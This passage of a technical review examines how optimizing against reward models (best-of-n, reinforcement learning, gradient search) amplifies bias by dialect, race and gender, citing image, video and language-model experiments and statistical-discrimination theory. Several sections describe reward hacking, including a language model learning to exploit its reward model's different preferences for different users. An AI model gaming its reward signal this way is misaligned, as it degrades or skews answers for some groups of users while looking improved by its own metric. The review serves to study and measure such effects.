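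They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. When quality rose and then fell as pressure increased, a well-chosen n or λ kept it near the peak. Some reward models made quality worse at any pressure, so the best setting for them was λ = 0, which is the base policy. Choosing n or λ this way requires measuring true quality, but only once, for calibration.

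*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft selection in simulated robot control. A model proposed up to 75 movements at a time, and a simulator with deliberate errors scored them for safety and progress. The researchers ran 60 tasks ten times with each of three kinds of error.

| Error in the scoring simulator | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, best soft setting |
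|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

The best λ differed for each kind of error. The right-hand column also shows only the best of four settings, so the optimizer's curse probably inflates it. With 600 runs per setting, the standard error of each difference is about 3 points if runs are independent (derived), so the evidence that soft selection helps is weak.

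### Whether stopping at the peak protects groups

A developer who tunes n this way looks at average quality, which a mean shift barely changes. If scores are normally distributed, quality keeps rising with n and never peaks, so a developer who plans to stop at the peak would never stop, even though the favored group's share of answers keeps growing too.

Soft selection doesn't separate the two effects either. In the normal model, the favored group's log odds rise by approximately d times the rise in the average score, measured in standard deviations. Halving the pressure in these units halves both the change in the log odds and the improvement in quality (derived).

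Groups of users face a different problem, because their peaks can be far apart. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones have more variable scores, selection helps at small n and harms at large n. For normal scores, they estimate the changeover at roughly

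n* = exp(m² / (2v²))

where m is the difference between the two average scores and v is the difference between their standard deviations. Suppose correct answers lead by one point on average. With v = 0.25, the changeover comes at about n = 3,000, but with v = 0.5, it comes at about n = 7 (derived). The formula is only a rough guide, and the true changeover can come at a considerably larger n. But it suggests that a moderate difference in noise between two dialects could move the peak a long way.

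The best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues can illustrate the drawback of using one n for everyone. This example assumes that a is 1 for all users, while c is 0.2 for the 90% who write in mainstream English and 0.4 for the 10% who write in African American Language. Quality then peaks at these values of n, all calculated from the formula.

| Whose average quality the developer maximizes | n | Gain for mainstream English users | Gain for African American Language users |
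|---|---|---|---|
| African American Language users | 12 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Everyone | 475 | 1.24 | 0.21 |
| Mainstream English users | 1,400 | 1.25 | 0 |

At the n where average quality across all users peaks, the majority gets 99% of its best possible gain, while the minority gets a third of its own. Between n = 12 and n = 475, average quality rises while quality for the minority falls. A developer could avoid this by choosing n separately for each group, but would need quality ratings from enough users of each dialect and a reliable way to tell which dialect a prompt is in.

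In the robot experiment, safe completion across all tasks and errors rose from 43.8% without selection to 47.0% with best-of-75, but it fell in one group. In the hardest tasks involving simulated human hands, with an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked out this group after seeing the results, so the size of the decline may be partly due to chance, though a larger set of runs that included the original ones showed a similar decline, from 77% to 64%.

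*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) found a similar conflict within a single set of 1,000 prompts based on film reviews. Average true quality improved as n increased from 1 to 32, but the number of unacceptable responses that the reward model rated as good rose from 104 to 210. If such failures are concentrated in one group's prompts, a developer who tracks only the average will miss them.

### Bold text and lists

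The closest experimental parallel to a mean shift for dialect involves formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) deliberately biased reward models toward bold text and lists, then measured how often each appeared in optimized answers.

The researchers started from 71,600 comparisons and removed every response with the formatting being tested. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had the formatting and the rejected one was the same text without it. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the rate at which the reward model preferred bold text over an otherwise identical copy rose from 57.5% to 88%. The same proportion of pairs with lists raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The most biased model was trained on both kinds of pair and preferred bold text 83% of the time and lists 80% of the time.

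The researchers used these reward models for best-of-n sampling from Llama 3 8B. With the most biased reward model, the share of answers containing bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model that had no added bias, though generally by less.

These results support the earlier warning about win rates from matched copies. Bold text increased by 0.37 in log odds, which under the normal model implies a d of about 0.36 at n = 4 and less at any larger n (derived). Treating the 83% win rate as a comparison of independent answers would give d = 1.35. The true shift may be somewhat larger than the bold-text estimate, because selection can change little on prompts that almost always or almost never produce bold text.

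Training had a much larger effect than best-of-n. The researchers started with a model that rarely used bold text and trained it with PPO or with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses. For DPO, the reward model ranked the responses. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's, after adjusting for length.

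| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27% | 10% |
| DPO, one round | 4% | 45% | 21% |
| DPO, three rounds | 27% | 56% | 33% |
| PPO | 23% | 47% | 29% |

Both versions of DPO used the same number of reward model scores. In the three-round version, each round started from the model the previous round produced, so the bias could compound in the way derived earlier for repeated best-of-n. But the added bias was probably not the only cause, because two public models trained from the same starting point with other reward models used bold text in 42% and 8% of their answers.

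A developer watching only the win rates would have seen steady improvement. Some of that improvement may have come from the formatting, since GPT-4 preferred the bold version in about 90% of matched pairs.

By analogy, a few hundred biased comparisons could make a reward model score a dialect lower on average, and optimization could then spread the effect through the output. The size of the change in bold text does not carry over to dialect, though, because a model can add bold text to almost any answer without changing a word, but has to change grammar and vocabulary throughout to switch dialects. Llama 3 8B also already used bold text in 43% of its answers, close to the 50% at which selection changes a share by the most percentage points, whereas most chatbots rarely write in African American Language. Readers may also find bold text and lists useful, so part of the increase could be an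 improvement. More bold text does not by itself give any group of users worse answers, so these experiments don't measure how well optimization serves different people.

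## Experiments on demographic attributes under optimization

Several research groups have optimized image, video or language models and checked for changes in how the models handled race, gender or dialect. The largest changes occurred in an experiment on images.

### Image reward models and apparent race

Reward models for images score how well a picture fits its prompt, how good it looks, or both. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) altered pictures of people at work to raise the pictures' scores, then checked whether each person's apparent race or gender had changed. The prompts, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", mentioned neither.

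The image generators in this experiment turn a grid of random noise into a picture in a single step, and the same prompt and noise give the same picture. The researchers calculated which small changes to the noise would raise the score, made those changes, and repeated this 100 times without altering the generator's weights. This method is called gradient search, and it differs from both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. It can find noise that best-of-n, which only chooses among random draws, would almost never encounter. Gradient search has no n or β, so its optimization pressure can't be placed on the same scale as that of other experiments.

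To get enough pictures of non-White people, the researchers first searched for noise that would produce a person of a chosen race and gender from the neutral prompt. A classifier then assigned a race to each picture before and after optimization. It used CLIP, a model that links images with text, to compare each picture with photographs of people who had reported their own race. The classifier labeled 1,114 (62%) of the 1,800 starting pictures White, 461 Black, 147 Asian and 78 Latino.

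The researchers included a control objective that depends only on the amount of fine detail in a picture and was not trained on any data. They also ran every objective in reverse, lowering the score instead of raising it.

| Objective | Non-White pictures that became White | White share of all pictures after raising the score | White share after lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% | 95% | 52% |
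| ImageReward | 76.1% | 90% | 63% |
| CLIP | 36.2% | 67% | 60% |
| PickScore | 21% | 54% | 63% |
| Aesthetic score | 20% | 44% | 66% |
| Control | 20% | 61% | 62% |

The first column weights the Asian, Black and Latino groups equally. Its last three figures and the other two columns are calculated from the group sizes and rates of change that Abdel Magid and colleagues report.

Even with the control, a fifth of the non-White pictures became White, so the search method or the classifier probably accounts for some of the changes. The labels for Latino people were the least stable, with a third of those pictures becoming White under the control. But the share of all non-White pictures that became White was about 70 percentage points higher with HPS than with the control, and about 56 points higher with ImageReward. Among pictures of Black people, the largest non-White group, 86% became White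 with HPS, compared with 10% under the control.

CLIP changed more than a third of non-White pictures to White, but it also changed 13% of White pictures to another group, so the White share rose only from 62% to 67%.

PickScore was trained on human preferences, as HPS and ImageReward were, but optimizing for it did not produce the drift toward White people. Pictures changed from non-White to White at about the same rate as under the control. But 16% of White pictures became Black, compared with 2% under the control, and the Black share of all pictures rose from 26% to 35% (derived). Training on human preferences therefore does not determine which group optimization favors.

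If the scores cause the drift, lowering them should reverse it. Lowering HPS scores reduced the White share from 62% to 52%, but lowering ImageReward scores barely changed it.

The classifier may exaggerate some of these results. HPS and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, which the classifier also uses, so a change that raises one of these scores could alter the classifier's output without making the person look different to a viewer. The published examples show obvious changes in appearance, but human ratings would show how often the classifier agrees with viewers.

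The 89.2% figure also doesn't describe what an ordinary user would see, because the researchers deliberately created the non-White starting pictures. They note that image generators often produce little diversity when a prompt doesn't specify race. As with rare dialects, the overall share of pictures showing White people would then rise by only a few percentage points, even if almost every picture of a non-White person changed to show a White person.

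Optimization also changed apparent gender. ImageReward turned more than 39% of pictures of women into pictures of men, and CLIP more than 26%.

### Sexualized pictures of women

In a separate test, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that named the person's gender, often with a race and an everyday activity such as riding a bike. A classifier rated each picture's sexual content as neutral, low, medium or high, and the researchers flagged everything above neutral. Optimizing for PickScore raised the flagged rate by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The largest average increase for any combination of generator and reward model was 25 points, also with PickScore.

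The content classifier might flag women's bodies more readily than men's, so the researchers also measured how much of each person's visible area was bare skin, excluding the face. PickScore increased this proportion 2.3 times as much for women as for men. This measure doesn't depend on a judgment about what is sexual, so classifier bias is less likely to explain the whole difference.

The prompt specifies gender in this test, so pictures of women compete only with other pictures of women. A reward model that scored sexualized pictures of women above ordinary ones could cause this harm even if it gave women and men the same average score, and a test that compared only those averages would miss it. One test also isn't enough, because PickScore did not drift toward White people but had the worst result for sexualization.

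### Scores for matched images

To look for the cause of these changes, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest on average. This held even when the prompt described the person with a negative word such as "dishonest", so the preference doesn't depend on associating White people with good qualities.

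This matches the drift under optimization. With HPS, 93% of the 147 pictures initially labeled Asian were later labeled White, and the rest Latino. With ImageReward, only 1.4% were still labeled Asian.

The reward model VQAScore, which the researchers tested only on matched pictures, instead scored White people above Black people when the description was positive and below them when it was negative. An average across all prompts could hide this reversal.

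Of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps on average across reward models, 27 named an occupation. Scores tended to be higher for the gender that holds most of the jobs in that occupation in the United States. Men also scored higher in some majority-female occupations, but women did not score higher in any majority-male ones. Optimization can exaggerate such a gap even if it accurately reflects the workforce.

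The matched pictures are imperfect, since some also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, and the rankings don't give a value for d.

The rankings also failed to predict the effect of optimizing for PickScore. PickScore's rankings slightly favored White people, and those of HPS favored them more strongly, yet optimizing for PickScore reduced the share of pictures showing White people. This may be because gradient search repeatedly makes small changes that raise a particular picture's score, and can end far from the ordinary pictures in the test. Average score gaps did predict the direction of change in the earlier sycophancy experiment, which used best-of-n. A developer who plans to use gradient search should therefore test the optimized pictures as well as the scores.

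### Training video models with the same scores

HPS and PickScore are also used to train video generators. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined the human preference data behind both, the reward models, and a video model before and after training on the reward models' scores. This can show whether a bias in the data reaches the videos.

The prompts described a person doing one of 42 activities, such as baking or driving. One set referred only to "a person", while each prompt in another set named one of seven ethnic groups but didn't specify gender. Three models that can interpret images labeled the main character's gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each video, and the researchers combined the labels by majority vote and across models.

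Both sets of preference data favored images of White people and had a gender imbalance. Cai and colleagues found that the reward models inherited and strengthened these preferences, and that training passed them on to the video model. The videos shifted toward whichever gender the reward model favored. Because the researchers trained the same base model with different reward models, this is stronger evidence that the scores caused the shift than a single before-and-after comparison would be.

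Training also made a character's apparent gender and ethnicity more consistent from frame to frame. This improves video quality, but it also makes stereotyped portrayals persist across more frames. A measure of bias in single frames would not capture this change.

Cai and colleagues write that reward models amplify bias, meaning that the scores are more biased than the human choices in the training data. Here, amplification means the increase in bias that happens later, during optimization. A reward model could exaggerate the preferences in its data and still have little effect on the videos if developers optimized only lightly.

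### A bias in how reward models treat users

In the closest study of language models, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) created pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, such as "I'm a black person. How do I achieve a long term savings goal?" and the same question from a white person. In 1,737 of the pairs, the race or gender should have made no difference to the answer.

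The researchers first tested the reward model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model scored each response under both prompts in the pair. They kept only responses with no racial or gendered words to swap, so the response text was identical under both prompts.

| Extra score under the White or male prompt | Race | Gender |
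|---|---|---|
| All responses | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Responses written for the White or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Responses written for the Black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

The same response therefore scored about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a White or male person. This difference cancels in training because it adds the same constant to the score of every response to a given prompt.

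The other rows show a second effect that does not cancel. Responses written for the White prompt gained more from being scored under that prompt than responses written for the Black prompt did. Half of this difference, about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, is the bonus each response receives when scored under its own prompt. The reward model thus gives slightly higher scores to responses that fit the group in the prompt, even though that group shouldn't matter.

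The own-prompt bonus behaves like a mean shift whose direction depends on the user. If one style of savings advice is more typical of answers to White users and another of answers to Black users, changing the user's race shifts the score difference between the two styles by 0.18 points, twice the bonus. Reinforcement learning can therefore favor different styles for the two users, even though it scores each user's answers separately.

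We can't convert this bonus to d without knowing how much scores vary among responses to one prompt. The bonus may also be an underestimate, because the test excluded responses that mentioned race or gender, where tailoring to a group is easiest to see.

### What happened during reinforcement learning

Demir and colleagues then used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter language model on these scores. They trained it for 1,000 steps on the pairs for which race and gender should not matter, and tested it every 100 steps. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and GRPO rescaled their scores to a standard deviation of about 1.

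The KL coefficient β was 0.001, very small after this rescaling. In the ideal solution, a score advantage of only 0.01 standard deviations would raise the log odds by 10 (a derivation). The penalty therefore did little to limit the change, and optimization pressure depended mostly on how long training ran.

Scores for ordinary prompts with no demographic information rose during training, so the model improved overall by the reward model's standard. At the same time, its treatment of the paired users became less equal on several tests:

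- **Decisions.** DiscrimEval asks for a yes-or-no decision about a person, for example whether to approve a loan. The researchers used 70 situations and varied the person's race and gender. The average difference between groups in the log odds of a yes grew, and was larger after ordinary training than after any of the modified methods they tried.
- **Equal treatment.** On 698 multiple-choice questions that call for treating two groups the same, ordinary training ended with the lowest accuracy of the methods compared.
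- **Written answers.** Three language models judged whether an answer's advice, tone and assumptions about the user's ability would stay the same for the other group, and whether it commented on race or gender unnecessarily. All four ratings fell.

The paper shows most of these changes as graphs without exact values, but another test gives a lower bound on the size of the effect. For each group, the researchers used that group's prompt to score both the model's answers to the group and its answers to the other group, after swapping words such as "he" and "she". Using the same prompt for both sets removes any constant the prompt adds to the scores. Before training, the two sets had almost the same scores. After training with a modified method, answers written for a group scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher under its own prompt than the swapped answers did. Ordinary training produced a larger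 gap in every group, so its gap was more than 0.41 points in all four groups and more than 0.97 in at least one.

This gap, averaged over the two groups in a pair, is the same quantity as the own-prompt bonus (derived). The bonus therefore grew from about 0.09 to more than 0.41 for race, and from about 0.15 to more than 0.41 for gender. The comparison is approximate because the first measurement excluded responses with racial or gendered words, but it is still direct evidence of amplification. The reward model's weights never changed, but the language model learned to write answers that exploited the reward model's different preferences for different users.

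The gap shows that the answers became more tailored to each group in ways the reward model scored higher. These results don't establish that one group received worse advice, because the judges rated whether treatment was equal rather than which group benefited. Overall improvement was also measured with the reward model used in training, so that measure can't show how much true quality rose.

Some of the difference between groups after reinforcement learning could have come from the language model learning to use details in a prompt more generally, including details that should not matter, rather than from the reward model's preferences. Before reinforcement learning, Demir and colleagues had trained the language model on 10,000 prompts that never mentioned people, and at that stage it treated groups almost equally but wasn't very helpful. The modified training methods, which try to equalize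 treatment across each pair, slowed the growth in differences but did not prevent it. This could be because the reward model's preferences were only part of the cause, or because the methods corrected for them imperfectly. Training with a reward model that ignored race and gender would help to separate these explanations.

The results also depended on the test. Bias on BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark for social bias, was lower after ordinary training than before it. In another set of runs that included prompts where race or gender did matter, bias on BBQ's ambiguous questions fell and then rose as ordinary training continued. A developer who tested only at the start and at the low point would have concluded that training had reduced the bias.

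### Dialect bias after preference training

In an earlier study, *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) found much less change. They trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless responses. They gave the model a tweet in either African American Language or mainstream English and measured how likely it was to describe the writer with traits such as "lazy" or "brilliant". Because the prompt never mentioned race, they call any difference between the dialects a covert bias.

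Before training, the model associated African American Language with both very unfavorable and very favorable traits, and mainstream English with more neutral ones. This pattern kept the same general shape after training with DPO, with a similar method called ORPO, and with RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that preference training had only a marginal effect on covert bias.

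However, their average results change somewhat. Positive numbers mean a stronger association with African American Language, measured in log odds or a similar logarithmic ratio.

| Model | Unfavorable traits | Favorable traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before training | 0.353 | 0.230 | 0.123 |
| After DPO | 0.551 | 0.238 | 0.313 |
| After ORPO | 0.606 | 0.371 | 0.235 |
| After RLOO | 0.426 | 0.281 | 0.145 |

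Unfavorable traits became more closely associated with African American Language after all three methods. Before training, these traits were about 1.4 times as likely to follow text in that dialect by this measure, and afterward they were about 1.5 to 1.8 times as likely (derived). The model's lean toward unfavorable rather than favorable traits also grew (last column, also derived). The averages have no margins of error, so the small change after RLOO could be noise. But the results fit a stable overall pattern with a moderately stronger negative bias better than they fit no change.

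The study also can't reveal much about what happens when a developer optimizes strongly for reward model scores, because its training barely raised them. After RLOO, Llama 3's average score fell from −6.84 to −7.10 on one reward model and rose from 0.062 to 0.064 on another. Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's much more extensively trained version, scored −4.74 and 0.095 on the same two reward models.

Barnhart and colleagues also measured a different outcome. They tested what the model inferred about someone who wrote in a dialect, but not which dialect the model used in its answers or how well it answered speakers of each one. The preference data were about helpfulness and harm, and may have contained few comparisons that could teach the model about dialect. So the study doesn't contradict the growth in group differences that Demir and colleagues found with a stronger form of training and a reward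 model known to respond to race and gender.

DPO changed Llama 3's trait associations less when Barnhart and colleagues first trained the model on examples of good answers. On tweets matched for meaning, the average change was 0.053 with that step and 0.175 without it. Most developers include such a step before preference training, which could make these associations harder to change in either direction.

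### How a mismatched baseline creates apparent amplification

All of these comparisons depend on the baseline chosen for the optimized model. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, show how much this choice can matter. They studied the image generator Stable Diffusion, without any reward model. For 62 occupations, they compared the share of women in generated pictures with the share in training pictures whose captions named the occupation.

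Women made up 10% of the engineers the generator produced, the same share as in training pictures of engineers whose captions did not mention gender. The prompts never mentioned gender either. Across all training pictures of engineers, the share was 25%, which made the generator seem at first to amplify the imbalance considerably. But many training captions mentioned gender, often because the person's gender was unusual for the job. For example, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had captions that mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those of male mechanics.

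The imbalance appeared to grow by an average of 12.57 percentage points across occupations and prompts. Most of that growth disappeared as the researchers made the captions and prompts more alike.

| Comparison with the generated pictures | Apparent growth in gender imbalance |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions without explicit gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
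| Similar captions without explicit gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last result is a lower bound on what ordinary users would experience, partly because captions that state a gender largely determine the gender in the picture. Captions that did not mention gender still showed 2.05 points of amplification, much less than the first comparison suggested.

In the image experiment by Abdel Magid and colleagues, using the intended racial mix as the baseline would overstate the effect of optimizing for HPS. The researchers tried to create starting pictures of four racial groups. If they made equal numbers of attempts for each group, as their list of prompts implies, a quarter of the pictures should have been White, and HPS would seem to have raised that share from 25% to 95%. But the search for starting noise often failed, and 62% of the pictures were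 already White before optimization (derived). The researchers avoided this error by classifying every picture both before and after optimization.

The control objective provides a second baseline by showing how often the apparent race changes when the search doesn't use a trained reward model. The language model studies have no equivalent. A comparable control would train the same model for the same number of steps on scores unrelated to race, gender or dialect.

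Prompts also need to be identical before and after optimization. Seshadri and colleagues found that "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly images of women. A developer who used the first prompt before optimization and the second afterward could find a large change in the gender balance of the images that the reward model did not cause.

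### Which studies varied the pressure

Measuring a model only before and after optimization can show that a group difference grew, but not whether it grew steadily, leveled off, or began to reverse. The earlier derivations allow any of these patterns when the two groups' scores have different spreads or tails.

| Study | How the model was optimized | When group differences were measured |
|---|---|---|
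| Abdel Magid and colleagues | Gradient search on the starting noise | Before and after 100 steps, with scores raised or lowered |
| Cai and colleagues | Training a video model with reward models | Before and after training |
| Demir and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Every 100 steps, up to 1,000 |
| Barnhart and colleagues | DPO, ORPO and RLOO | Before and after training, with one longer DPO run |

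Only Demir and colleagues measured group differences at many points in the same training run. They report progress in steps rather than KL divergence, so we can't tell from their results whether the differences grew with the square root of KL divergence, as predicted for a constant mean shift, or in proportion to it, as predicted for unequal noise.

Barnhart and colleagues compared models trained with DPO for one pass through the data with models trained for three, but they also changed the learning rate, batch size and optimization algorithm. Any difference between the models could have come from those changes rather than from longer training.

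None of the four studies used best-of-n, although it would be the easiest way to vary optimization pressure precisely. A researcher could generate 1,024 responses to each prompt once, record their scores and group attributes, and calculate which response would be selected at every smaller n. These scores would also show the spread within each group, which is needed to predict the result.

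## Shrinking scores toward a prior

When Smith and Winkler described the optimizer's curse, they also proposed a remedy. The decision-maker starts with a prior, which describes how good the options are likely to be before any are estimated, and moves each estimate toward it. Noisier estimates move further. Applied to a reward model, this shrinkage makes scores better predictions of quality. Its effect on groups depends on whether every score shrinks by the same factor.

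### From a score to an expected quality

Suppose that the quality of the base policy's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution, and that each score adds independent, normally distributed noise. The average quality of answers with a given score is then

posterior mean = prior mean + reliability × (score − prior mean)

With a quality variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the reliability is 1/1.25 = 0.8. If answers to the prompt have an average quality of 1, an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6.

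With a prior mean of zero and best-of-16 selection, the winning score averages 1.97 but the winner's true quality averages 1.58, so the unadjusted score leads to disappointment of 0.39 on average. Multiplying the winning score by 0.8 lowers its average to 1.58, which makes the expected disappointment zero. The same holds for any n, and for other ways of picking an answer based on its score, because the posterior mean already allows for the noise that a high score is likely to contain.

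Posterior means are still biased for answers of a given true quality, whereas raw scores are right on average. Answers with a true quality of 3, for example, have raw scores that average 3 but posterior means that average only 2.4. A developer who has picked an answer by its score needs the posterior mean, because it is right on average for answers with a given score.

The blogger titotal tried the correction on simulated charities in *The best cause will disappoint you*. Each run had 30 charities. Their true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the errors in their estimates had a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high. Multiplying every estimate by 0.8 made the top one as likely to be too low as too high.

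That simulation used the correct prior and the correct amount of noise. A developer who assumes a reliability of 0.8 when it is 0.5 would predict a quality of 2.0 for the winner of best-of-16, when the true average is 1.25. An error in the prior mean also shifts the predicted quality, by a fifth of the error at a reliability of 0.8 and by half at 0.5 (all derived).

If several answers share an error, treating their errors as independent leads the developer to overcorrect. Hu and Tang handle this by shrinking the distance between each answer's score and the average score by one factor, and the distance between that average and the prior by another. The formula also assumes normal distributions. If the errors have heavy tails, an extreme score is especially likely to be a mistake, and multiplying it by the usual reliability shrinks it too little.

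### Estimating the prior from data

Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the same scores it corrects. If scores are unbiased, their average estimates the prior mean, and their variance minus the noise variance estimates the variance of quality. The noise variance has to be estimated separately. Scoring an answer twice doesn't reveal it, because the score normally stays the same.

A developer can instead estimate the reliability directly by plotting human ratings of a sample of answers against the reward model's scores and taking the slope of the best-fitting line. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, point out that employers could do the same with test scores by evaluating workers after hiring them. Random errors by the raters don't bias the slope, but errors that raters share with the reward model make the scores look more reliable than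 they are.

In their experiments on self-rewritten instructions, Hu and Tang estimated noise from how much results varied between test questions. With 16 questions, the winning rewrites' measured advantage over the average candidate was too high by an average of 5.0 percentage points. Shrinkage reduced that error to within 0.6 points. However, reliability estimates from single runs were imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

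The hard part of shrinking scores by group is deciding how much of a wider spread is noise. In the earlier dialect example, scores have a variance of 1.25 for answers in mainstream English and 2 for answers in African American Language. The extra variance is all noise, so the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. A developer who assumed a noise variance of 0.25 for both dialects would attribute the extra spread to quality and calculate a reliability of 0.875 for African American Language. The correction would then favor the noisier scores even more than the raw ranking does.

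### One factor for the whole prompt

If every score for a prompt shrinks toward the same mean by the same factor, the answers stay in the same order. For any n, best-of-n therefore selects the same answer as it would without shrinkage, and only that answer's predicted quality changes.

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the prior mean adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt, so it cancels. Only the ratio of the scores to the penalty coefficient β matters, so multiplying every score by the reliability r has the same effect as dividing β by r. At a reliability of 0.8, using shrunken scores with β = 0.1 is equivalent to using the original scores with β = 0.125.

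Uniform shrinkage also doesn't correct a mean shift between groups. It multiplies the shift and the spread of the scores by the same factor, so d doesn't change. A shift of d = 0.2 still raises the favored group's share from 50% to 66% at n = 1,024. In reinforcement learning, shrinkage reduces the favored group's gain at a given β, but it also reduces the improvement in quality. A developer who lowers β to recover the lost quality also restores the full group difference.

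Research on A/B tests, in which companies compare versions of a product, also distinguishes estimating from choosing. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) defines regret as the loss from failing to pick the truly best version, so it depends only on which version is picked. In the paper's simulations, picking the version with the best raw result had the lowest regret whenever the versions really differed, although other methods often estimated the winner's value better. Hu and Tang likewise found that using posterior means to decide which rewrites to accept did no better than the rule of accepting the top-scoring rewrite if it outscored the current instruction.

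When reliability depends on the user's group, the scores for all answers to one prompt still shrink by the same factor. As derived earlier for a reward model that compresses uncertain scores, best-of-n picks the same answer, but reinforcement learning improves answers less for users with noisier scores. Shrinkage concentrates KL divergence where the scores are most informative, which is efficient on average but widens the gap between users.

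### Different factors for competing answers

Shrinkage can change which answer wins when some answers' scores are more reliable than others. In the dialect example, it multiplies scores by 0.8 for mainstream English and by 0.5 for African American Language. The table compares this with ranking by raw scores and with dividing each score by its group's standard deviation, which gives both groups equal shares of the winning answers. The base policy writes half its answers in each dialect, and all figures are derived.

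| Ranking by | Share of wins in African American Language, n = 16 | Average quality of winners, n = 16 | Share of wins in African American Language, n = 1,024 | Average quality of winners, n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 64% | 1.36 | 92% | 2.26 |
| Score divided by group's standard deviation | 50% | 1.41 | 50% | 2.60 |
| Posterior mean | 36% | 1.43 | 8% | 2.74 |

Noise increases the spread of raw scores but pulls posterior means toward the average, because a noisy score carries little information about quality. The standard deviation of raw scores is 1.41 for African American Language and 1.12 for mainstream English. For posterior means, it is 0.71 and 0.89, respectively. The ratio between the groups inverts exactly, so if their base shares are equal, their shares after optimization swap. In reinforcement learning at 10 nats, the share of answers in African American Language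 falls from 97% with raw scores to 3% with posterior means.

An answer in African American Language now has to score 1.6 times as far above average as a mainstream one to rank equally. Fewer such answers win, but at n = 16 the average quality of those that do rises from 1.2 to 1.3, while that of winning mainstream answers falls from 1.6 to 1.5. Shrinkage thus narrows the quality gap between the answers people see in the two dialects, but makes answers in African American Language much less common.

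Another version of titotal's charity simulation also shows this reversal. In it, half the charities were speculative, with errors four times as large as the others', so the correct shrinkage factors were 0.2 for the speculative ones and 0.8 for the rest. A speculative charity had the highest raw estimate 93% of the time, but after shrinkage, a charity with good evidence came first 90% of the time. Between the top charity of each type, the raw ranking picked the better one about 30% of the time and the corrected ranking did so 75% of the time.

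### Statistical discrimination

Economists had studied this penalty on noisy scores decades earlier. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) describes an employer who dislikes no group and predicts each applicant's ability from a test score and the applicant's race. If the test is less reliable for Black applicants, the employer gives their scores less weight. A Black applicant with a high score then gets a lower prediction than a white applicant with the same score, while a Black applicant with a low score can get a higher prediction than a white applicant with that score.

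Phelps treated this as a further case, but his main analysis assumed that ability varied more among Black applicants, which makes a test more informative about them and favors those with high scores. As with the dialect scores, a wider spread has opposite effects depending on whether it comes from ability or noise.

Aigner and Cain objected that the model doesn't produce discrimination between groups if the employer hires everyone. If the groups have the same average ability and each worker's pay equals their predicted ability, Black workers earn less than white workers with the same score when scores are high and more when scores are low, so average pay is equal.

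This balance disappears when the employer hires only from the top. In Aigner and Cain's extreme example, a test measures ability perfectly for white applicants and not at all for Black applicants, and the employer hires anyone whose expected ability is above the common average. Half of the white applicants get jobs and none of the Black applicants do, although ability is distributed identically in the two groups. They thought this version fit college admissions better than most hiring. It fits best-of-n even better, because best-of-n keeps only one answer in n.

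In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (2021), Emelianov, Gast and colleagues extend their earlier analysis of raw estimates to a decision-maker who ranks by posterior means, and prove that the same reversal occurs in large pools. They also bound the quality lost by selecting both groups at equal rates instead of by posterior mean. For the dialect example, their formula gives a bound of about 12%, while the actual loss in the table is about 1% of the achievable quality at n = 16 and 5% at n = 1,024. Selecting at equal rates therefore comes close to the best possible quality unless selection is extreme.

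In this model, selecting the same fraction of each group's answers always beats selecting by raw score if the estimates are unbiased, but a mean shift weakens that guarantee. If the shift against African American Language is d = 0.6, the theorem guarantees an improvement only when the decision-maker selects fewer than 0.5% or more than half of the answers (calculated from its formula). The shift and the noise push the raw ranking in opposite directions, so they can offset each other by chance and leave each group's share of the selected answers close to optimal.

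### A common mean or a mean for each group

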